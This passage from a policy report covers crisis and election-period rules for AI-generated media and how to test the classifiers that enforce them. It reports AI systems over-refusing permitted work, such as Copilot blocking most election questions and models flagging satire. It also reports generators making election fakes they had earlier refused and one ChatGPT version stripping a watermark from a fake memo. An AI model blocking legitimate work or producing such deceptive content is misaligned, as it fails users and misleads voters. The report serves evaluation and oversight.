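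Six users reported the video, but Meta's software didn't send it to a human reviewer. A classifier put it in the queue for outside fact-checkers on the day it appeared, but none of them reviewed it. The news agency AFP had debunked a very similar video, but Meta applies a fact-check only to identical or nearly identical copies, and the text added to this one may have made it too different to qualify.

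Meta had kept Israel designated under the protocol since the attacks of 7 October 2023, about 20 months earlier, and added Iran when the war began. But the designation didn't change the automated systems, which assessed the video with their usual models and thresholds. The long designation may have been justified, since Israel was at war for much of those 20 months. But when the protocol is already on, it can't give reviewers a fresh warning of a new danger.

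The Board thought Meta should have labelled the video but left it up, because it was unlikely to lead to imminent violence. Some members also wanted Meta to stop recommending such videos. Meta's policy staff examined the video only after the Board had chosen the case, and decided that too much time had passed for a label to be useful. They were partly right, since a label added months later can't help someone who had been looking for news of relatives in Haifa. But the Board had found unlabelled versions still circulating weeks after the post.

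In war, AI-generated footage can also depict an event that really happened. Israel's foreign minister shared a video of a strike on Evin prison in Tehran. Israel had attacked the prison, but analysts later judged that the video was probably AI-generated. A label on such a video should identify the footage as artificial without suggesting that the attack never happened.

### Contempt of court

British law on court reporting is the clearest model of a restricted period that begins with an event. Under the *Contempt of Court Act 1981*, a publisher can be liable without intending to interfere with a trial, but only if the publication creates a substantial risk of seriously impeding or prejudicing proceedings that are "active" when it appears. The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

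Schedule 1 of the *Contempt of Court Act 1981* lists the events that make a criminal case active, including an arrest without a warrant, the issue of a warrant or summons, and a charge. The case becomes active at the first of these events and remains so until an acquittal, a sentence or the abandonment of the case. If police obtain a warrant but arrest nobody within 12 months, the case stops being active, but a later arrest makes it active again. An appeal also starts a new active period.

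A documentary-maker might use AI to reconstruct a robbery and give the robber the suspect's face. The film could influence jurors if it were shown a week before the trial, even if it were accurate. After the sentence, it would be an ordinary illustration. Labelling the film as AI-generated would not fully protect the trial, since the fake confession in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment influenced even people who believed the warning that it was fake.

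The period sets when the rule applies, but judges still consider the likely effect of each publication. In 1986 the Court of Appeal let the *News of the World* publish allegations about the cricketer Ian Botham because the related libel trial was at least ten months away, long enough for potential jurors to forget them. The law therefore combines an exact start date with a judgment about content that depends on context. The classifier design described earlier similarly separates a rule table from a content score.

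As with silence periods, material already online can become a problem when restrictions begin. A Scottish judge held in 2001 that an article on a website counts as published for as long as people can read it. On that view, the documentary-maker could lawfully post the reconstruction in March and be at risk in April, after an arrest, without doing anything new.

An arrest is also a poor trigger if it isn't made public. Police now treat arrests as private, so journalists may not know that a case is active (Tobitt, 2024, *Secret arrests could mean publishers don't know they are in contempt*). The Act gives a defence to publishers who took reasonable care and had no reason to suspect that a case was active, but they have to prove this.

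The Southport case exposed another problem with the contempt rule. Police arrested the attacker on the day of the murders, so the rule applied immediately, and some people later blamed it for stopping the authorities from correcting the rumours. The Law Commission advises on law reform in England and Wales. Its *Summary of Contempt of Court Report (Part 1) on Liability* (2025) recommended starting the period at charge instead of arrest, and ending it at the verdict or guilty plea. Prosecutors charged the attacker on 1 August, he pleaded guilty on 20 January 2025 and a judge sentenced him three days later. The change would have cut three days from each end of the period of almost six months, including the first three days, when the rumours spread.

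The contempt rule probably did not require the authorities to withhold as much as they did. The Law Commission thinks that publishing a suspect's name, age, nationality and ethnicity will generally not prejudice a trial, even after charge. It refused to describe any category of information as always safe to publish, because immigration status, for example, could matter in a trial for an immigration offence. A cautious police press officer may therefore still say nothing.

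### Who declares a crisis now

| Trigger | Who declares it | On what evidence | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Crisis Policy Protocol | Meta | An internal list of conditions that may or may not lead to activation | No published limit |
| EU Digital Services Act, article 36 | The European Commission, on the recommendation of a board of national regulators | A serious threat to public security or health in the EU or significant parts of it | Three months, with an extension of up to three more |
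| Ofcom's crisis measures in the UK | Each platform | A serious threat to public safety linked to a significant increase in certain illegal or harmful content | 90 days |
| Contempt of court | Nobody; a legal step starts it | An arrest, warrant, summons or charge | Until the case ends |

Meta's *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2023) describes the aims of its crisis system but not the conditions for using it. After the riots, the Board asked for core criteria that would activate the protocol immediately. Meta replied in *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (June 2025) only that it was assessing whether this was feasible. It did name some signals it checks before designating a crisis, including a rise in user reports and gaps in normal enforcement. These signals appear only after harmful posts have started to spread.

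Article 36 lets the Commission require very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce their contribution to a crisis. The law's introductory text, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives armed conflict, terrorism, earthquakes, hurricanes and pandemics as examples. A riot in one city may not meet the threshold of a threat to a "significant part" of the EU. The procedure also requires a board's recommendation and then a Commission decision, which is too slow for a fake that does its damage in an afternoon. It suits a long war or an epidemic better. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organization, and other groups objected when negotiators added the mechanism behind closed doors. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach* suggests that the three-month limit may have been a response to such criticism.

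In *Crisis response protocol* (2026), Ofcom, the British communications regulator, lets each platform choose its own warning signs and decide when a crisis has begun on its service. It rejected a central declaration because a surge on one service may barely appear on another, and no public body can watch every platform's internal data. The think tank Demos had proposed a response within eight hours, but Ofcom declined to set a deadline and said platforms should act "as soon as reasonably practicable".

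The measures cover content such as hate, threats and terrorism, but not misinformation that is otherwise lawful. They therefore probably would not cover the Pentagon picture or the Haifa video. The measures are recommendations, and platforms can meet their legal duties in other ways.

### Designing a trigger

Declaring a crisis too late leaves people unprotected when rumours spread fastest, and never ending it makes emergency restrictions permanent. A short first period reduces both risks, because a mistake then does little harm.

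Suppose strict rules do 1 unit of harm on each quiet day, by blocking or slowing harmless posts, and prevent a net 9 units on each day of a real crisis. If *q* is the chance that a crisis has begun, a one-day declaration is worthwhile when 9*q* > 1 − *q*, that is, when *q* is above 10%. Now suppose the declaration has to run for 90 days and a real crisis lasts nine, as the riots did. The strict rules would prevent 81 units of harm during the crisis and do 81 units in the 81 days after it, so declaring would gain nothing even if the crisis were certain. These figures are invented, and the 90 days in Ofcom's measures are a maximum, but a long fixed period gives a careful manager a reason to wait.

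A platform could use the following rule:

1. **Opening.** Start a 24-hour period when two independent signs appear, such as a police statement and a sharp rise in reports about the same event. At least one must come from outside the platform, because bots can produce the other.
2. **Scope.** Name the event, the places and the kinds of content that the stricter rule covers. Exempt corrections and safety information.
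3. **Renewal.** Let a named manager extend the period by 72 hours at a time, with written reasons.
4. **Lapse.** If nobody renews it, the period ends and the platform restores any posts it restricted only because of the crisis.
5. **Limit.** After 30 days, require approval from someone outside the crisis team. After 90, change the ordinary rules or stop.
6. **New events.** Make a separate declaration for each new event, even during a longer crisis.

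In 2024, the police statement at noon on 30 July and the attack on a mosque that day would have justified opening a period that evening, a week before Meta acted. The period would have come up for renewal on 31 July and on 3, 6, 9 and 12 August. On 9 August the manager could have cited the protest planned for the next day. By 12 August there would have been no obvious reason to continue, so the period would have ended then, eight days before Meta's did.

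Governments should not be able to declare a crisis period alone, because a minister facing protests could call them a crisis. Ofcom asks platforms to take account of a formal notice issued after a minister's direction, but the notice doesn't settle whether a crisis exists. Platforms have a reason to delay, since a declaration takes staff away from other work. Publishing the criteria beforehand and the time of each declaration afterwards would let outsiders check for both unjustified declarations and delays.

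A company that runs an AI generator can use the same declaration. During a flood, for example, it could put "Not real" across the middle of any realistic picture of the affected towns, so that a fake of a collapsed bridge doesn't send drivers the wrong way. The restriction would cover only those towns, so users elsewhere could still make pictures of floods.

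## Testing whether the rule and the classifier work

A time-dependent rule can fail because people disagree about what it requires, or because the classifier applies it badly. Testers should first check whether people agree on how the rule applies, since a classifier can't be right about a case that has no agreed answer.

### Changing one fact at a time

The basic test takes one clip, changes a single fact about it and checks whether the decision changes as it should. Researchers already build pairs of test cases this way for other kinds of harm. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) keeps a picture fixed and changes the text, or the reverse. One picture shows a protective railing at the edge of a drop. A question about standing "behind" the railing is safe, but changing the word to "beyond" makes it dangerous.

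A tester can change the date, country, caption and audience without changing the file. A satire cue within a clip is harder to vary, because the tester has to edit the clip without changing anything else in it. *SafetyPairs* (2025) used this kind of edit on images to create more than 1,500 pairs that differ only in the feature that matters for safety. These pairs were consistently harder for content-screening models to classify.

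A set for the Reyes clip might include these pairs:

| Fact changed | Clip | First version | Second version | Should the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Hospital clip with its last line | 90 days before the vote | 1 day before | Yes |
| Date | Cartoon of Reyes padlocking a hospital | 90 days before | 1 day before | No |
| Country of the election | New, labelled AI caricature, two days before the vote | Brazil | A country that allows it | Yes |
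| Country of the user | Request for the hospital clip | Reyes's country | Abroad | No |
| Caption | Real footage of a polling-station queue | "Busy morning here" | "Voting has moved to Monday" | Yes |
| Audience | Hospital clip with its last line, 1 day before | 5,000 expected viewers | 500,000 | Yes |
| Satire cue | Hospital clip, 30 days before | With its last line | Without it | Yes |
| Satire cue | Newsreader giving a wrong polling date | No label | "Satire" across the picture | No |

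Some pairs should add a fact that shows a suspicious post is harmless. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026), one user posts the same thing to several Reddit communities, which looks like spam but is legitimate promotion of open-source software. In another case, a request for advice looks harmless but is seen to be harmful once the user's earlier comments reveal a bankruptcy.

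Average accuracy is a poor measure here. Suppose a test set has 100 pairs in which the decision should change between versions and 100 in which it should stay the same. A classifier that ignores context, such as the date, gives both versions of a pair the same answer. It gets one version right in each of the first 100 pairs and could get both right in the rest, so it could score 75%.

Testers should therefore count a pair as correct only if both decisions are right, and report the two groups separately. For pairs where the answer should change, *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* calls the share of correct pairs the correct flip rate. The highest rate was 35% on 457 pairs where only the caption changed, and 25% on 1,050 pairs where the image changed. The models' overall scores were much higher, so a company that published only those would have hidden these failures.

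About 250 pairs for each fact are enough to measure a rate of 80% to within five percentage points, so five facts would need 1,250 pairs, or 2,500 versions.

### Labels from several political sides

People have to decide the right answers, and their politics may affect their judgments. At least two people from each main political side should judge every version, and nobody should see both versions of a pair, because comparing them would reveal what the tester changed. With three sides, this requires 15,000 judgments, or 250 hours of work at one minute each.

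An AI model would be cheaper than human labellers but is not a neutral substitute for them. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave models left-wing and right-wing personas and had them judge hate speech about political groups. Judgments differed between the left-wing and right-wing personas, most clearly in a large model, Llama-3.1-70B. Because these partisans were simulated, the result is stronger evidence about AI labellers than about human ones.

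Human labellers will disagree as well. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers reviewed cases in which AI models had disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe, and they agreed on the better decision in only 40% of those cases. A majority vote would hide such disagreements. It is better to ask labellers three separate questions: whether the clip could pass for real, whether it contains a cue, and what the rule requires. If they agree on the facts but not on the decision, the rule needs rewriting. If they can't agree on the facts, the system should send such clips to a person.

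Labellers should also judge the same clips under the summer rule and the last-days rule. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label the same 62 pairs of images under five written policies. The share judged unsafe ranged from 0% to 59%, depending on the policy. If the stricter last-days rule barely changes what labellers would block, it adds little protection. If they would block half of all political jokes under it, the rule is too broad, however well the classifier applies it.

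### Errors in a week of 10,000 requests

Suppose a generator receives 10,000 requests in a week, 100 of them deceptive. The company can choose between two settings:

| Setting | Deceptive requests caught | Deceptive requests missed | Harmless requests stopped | Share of stopped requests that were deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 60 (60%) | 40 | 99 (1%) | 38% |
| Strict | 90 (90%) | 10 | 792 (8%) | 10% |

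The strict setting catches 30 more deceptive requests but wrongly blocks 693 more harmless ones. It is worthwhile only if missing a deceptive request does more than about 23 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one.

Whether the harm reaches that level depends on the date and the starting value. In the earlier threshold table, a missed deception does only six times the harm of a wrongful block on the last day, so the loose setting is right even then. Someone who puts the ratio at five 90 days before the vote would get a ratio of 60 on the last day, and would switch to the strict setting about 24 days before the vote. If wrongful blocks also did three times as much harm on the last day, the ratio that day would be 20 instead of 60, and the loose setting would be right.

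Deception may also become more common near the vote. If 500 of the 10,000 requests were deceptive, the break-even ratio would fall from 23 to about 4.4, so six times the harm would be enough.

Harmful posts may be a tiny share of everything on a platform. The UK's Electoral Commission used AI to scan about three million posts around the local elections of May 2026. Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*, reports that the AI flagged 147 items, and that staff found ten of them seriously misleading and referred those to platforms or the police. Those ten were about one in 300,000 of the posts scanned. A classifier that wrongly flagged even 1% of three million posts would have given the staff about 30,000 to check.

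The pilot's figures don't show how many deceptive posts the software missed. Checking a random sample would hardly help, because even if staff examined 1,000 unflagged posts and found no deceptive ones, there could still be as many as 9,000 among the three million. A better method is to put known fakes into an internal copy of the system, where no voter can see them. If the software catches 180 out of 200, it catches about 90% of fakes like those, give or take four points. It may do worse on kinds of fake that nobody thought to include.

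### Wrongful blocking of satire

An average error rate can hide how often satire is wrongly stopped. Suppose 500 of the 9,900 harmless requests are satire and the strict setting stops 400 of them. It would stop 80% of satire and only about 4% of the other harmless requests, but the overall rate would still be 8%. The results should therefore report the rate for satire separately.

Two studies suggest that classifiers will handle satire badly. *Moderating Harm* (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on YouTube comments and found that humour, satire and ambiguity were a common source of wrongful flags for bullying. For example, GPT flagged "Can't sing for nothing!!!!", an ordinary exaggeration about a performer. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that, of the themes it studied, politics had the strongest association with wrongful judgments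 of toxicity. Political satire carries both risks, but both studies concern abusive language, and no published audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to give a rate for wrongful blocking of election satire.

A simple check is to send the system material it should almost never refuse. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) did this repeatedly with Wikipedia articles. Between July and September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. A company could send the same few hundred jokes about candidates every week, choosing only jokes that labellers from every side had judged harmless. A sudden rise in refusals would alert the company to a change before satirists complained.

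### Equal treatment of parties and languages

The simplest test of political fairness replaces Reyes with her main rival and changes nothing else. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, used a similar design when it asked six generators for pictures of fifteen public figures at a protest, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Labellers have to judge each version separately because some swaps change the meaning. For example, a promise to close every hospital may be plausible from one candidate and absurd from another.

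Comparing block rates on real traffic is less reliable, because supporters of one party may post more deceptive clips. Small samples are also misleading. If a system blocks 8% of harmless clips about one party and 11% of those about another, 100 clips per party are too few to distinguish the difference from chance, and about 1,000 per party are barely enough.

Fairness between candidates includes fairness to the less famous ones. Greene and colleagues found that during its strict weeks in 2024, Stability AI blocked 96% of requests about people on the presidential tickets but 31.5% of requests about other politicians. Whether this difference helped or hurt the other politicians depends on how many of the refusals were mistakes.

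Blocking rates can differ even more between languages. For *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues wrote 100 questions that citizens might ask about the 2024 European and American elections, translated them into nine other languages and sent each one twice to Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. Copilot blocked 93% of the questions about the European election in English and 23% in Greek. Wording also mattered. In a smaller test across five languages, Copilot blocked 71.8% of prompts with European keywords and 91% of those with American ones.

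Stanusch and colleagues treat heavier blocking as better protection and praise Google's Gemini for blocking 98% of election prompts. This is the weakest part of the audit, because the prompts were a mixture and many took an ordinary voter's point of view, so a great many of the blocks may have been wrong. A fair comparison would need harmful and harmless questions in every language, with a separate error rate for each. Native speakers would also have to judge the satire.

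### Repeating the test as the vote approaches

A single audit goes out of date quickly. When Stanusch and colleagues repeated part of their test three months later, Copilot's block rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. They found the change by chance. Greene and colleagues found only one request out of 400 that OpenAI blocked every week, and only two that Stability AI did. They point out that fixed prompts gradually become less relevant to the news. A good test would therefore repeat the same core prompts every week and add new ones based on current headlines.

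Recent tests of image generators also found that some safeguards had improved and others had weakened. In October 2026, the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, repeated its spring tests of six generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one company had made real improvements. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) gives examples of the changes. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons.

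Testers also have to cover every version of a product. In the first round, one version of ChatGPT refused to remove a "fictional" watermark from a fake government memo, while a faster version removed it. OpenAI has since closed that gap. Testers have to examine the finished pictures as well as count refusals. When asked for a scene of someone tampering with ballots, Runway's generator replaced the ballots with ordinary post, but Gemini put the ballots back when Ahmed's team uploaded the picture. A count of refusals would not have shown the safeguard or how easily another tool undid it.

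### Rehearsals, faulty dates and the closing minute

About three weeks before the strict period, a company can run the strict setting on live requests without acting on its decisions. Staff then check a sample of what it would have stopped. The rehearsal should also test how long a reviewer takes at 23:00 on a Saturday, whether the lawyer answers the phone, and whether a successful appeal restores a post.

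A smaller election is a useful rehearsal for a larger one. The British pilot ran from April to June to leave time for evaluation, and a human analyst had to review every potential deepfake before the Electoral Commission took any action. The commission aims to warn candidates within three hours of a fake's appearance. A rehearsal can test this by planting a clip and recording how long after it appears someone calls the candidate.

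The test should then break the calendar on purpose:

| Fault | Effect if nobody notices | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| "08/11" read as 11 August instead of 8 November | Strict period runs in August and not in November | Reject a date that differs from the election authority's |
| No date | Code may treat the vote as happening now, or never | Keep the year-round rules, put "Not real" across realistic clips of candidates and alert a person |
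| Run-off missing | Corner label returns too early | Require a provisional entry for every possible run-off |
| Clock an hour slow | Strict period starts and ends an hour late | Compare two independent clocks |

For Reyes's election, the strict period for candidates ends at 21:00 on Monday 9 November. A tester should send the same request for the hospital clip at 20:59 and 21:01. The 20:59 request should produce a cartoon, and the 21:01 request should produce a realistic clip with a corner label, or with the large statement if Reyes is in a run-off. A request for a scene of officials shredding ballots should produce a cartoon at both times, because that rule applies all year. On a platform, the tester should also check that the system has compared stored scores with the new thresholds and lifted restrictions that no longer apply.

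### Signs of failure during the campaign

Some failures appear only when people respond to the rule. If saboteurs prepare their clips in advance, provenance data will show that a larger share of the deceptive clips posted in the last days were made before the strict period. If that share rose from the 40% assumed in the earlier estimate to 60% at the next election, it would suggest that the dated block had changed when people made their fakes more than how many they made. This count would miss clips without provenance data, which may well be the worst ones.

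The satire exemption can also become a routine defence. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reports that Democrats in New York asked election officials to investigate an AI advertisement from a Republican campaign for governor because it allegedly lacked the required label. The Republican said it was satire, which may be true. A single case proves little, but a platform can measure what proportion of the clips their makers call satire fail the five-question test, and whether that proportion rises near the vote.

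Satirists who give up are harder to detect, because the rate of wrongful blocks falls when they stop making requests. In the earlier example, the strict setting stopped 400 of 500 satirical requests. If 300 of those 500 requests were not made the following year and the classifier had not changed, it would stop 160 of the remaining 200. The overall rate of wrongful blocks would fall from 8% to 5.8%, even though the rule was no fairer. To detect this, a company needs to compare how much satirical accounts post during the strict period with how much they post in the same weeks of a year without an election, and to ask those who stopped why they did.

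The easiest failure to find is a rule that stays in force after the vote. The share of blocked requests should fall within minutes of the deadline for ending the rule. If the share is still high a week later, as it was at Stability AI, either someone forgot to end the rule or the company extended it without saying so.

### A public review after the vote

A large public database does not guarantee a useful review. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must report each moderation decision in the EU to a central database. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion of these reports from the eight largest social media platforms, covering March to October 2024, a period that included the European Parliament elections in June. The study looked for changes in the number of decisions, the delay before each one and the reasons given.

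Tessa and colleagues found no meaningful change around the elections. Most platforms' activity rose only slightly faster just after the vote than before it. They also found no sign that platforms had dealt with election posts months later. Either the platforms changed little, or the database can't show what they changed because its records are often too vague. For example, TikTok suspended a large number of accounts on 10 May, but described its reasons too generally for anyone to tell whether the suspensions were related to the election. X reported a delay of exactly zero throughout, so its records can't be used to determine whether it acted faster near the vote.

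A review of a dated rule would need fewer but more detailed records. For each decision, the company should state which clause applied, which election it concerned, when the clip appeared, when the company acted and what happened on appeal. It should also publish when each setting changed, and the error rates for satire, each party and each language. Outside researchers should have access to a sample of the clips, with personal details removed, so that they can check whether the company was right to label them "deceptive". The company could publish half of the test pairs and keep the other half secret for the next election, since a classifier trained on the published pairs would pass them without having improved.

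### Outcomes that no test can measure

Evaluators cannot measure how many votes a rule keeps from being changed. Suppose two million people vote in Reyes's election and the late hospital clip changes 1,230 votes, as estimated earlier, or 0.06% of the total. A poll would need to survey more than a million voters to detect that change, and it still couldn't show that the clip caused it.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-enabled misinformation had meaningfully affected the British and European elections of 2024, according to the technology news site DIGIT. They identified 16 viral cases in the British campaign and 11 in the European and French ones. This is good evidence against a large effect, but a few hundred votes in a close constituency could have changed without being detected.

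Testers can instead measure how many people saw a fake before anyone acted, and estimate how much harm it could do. In *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact rated 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation seen between January 2025 and March 2026. It judged that 58.9% had very little or no potential for specific harmful consequences. The 112 were selected examples, so the percentage doesn't apply to all AI fakes, and rating potential harm still requires judgment.

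No one can count the fakes or the jokes that people decided not to make because of the rule. Companies also can't read encrypted messages, so the cousin's copy of the Reyes clip may never appear in any company's figures, either as a catch or as a miss.
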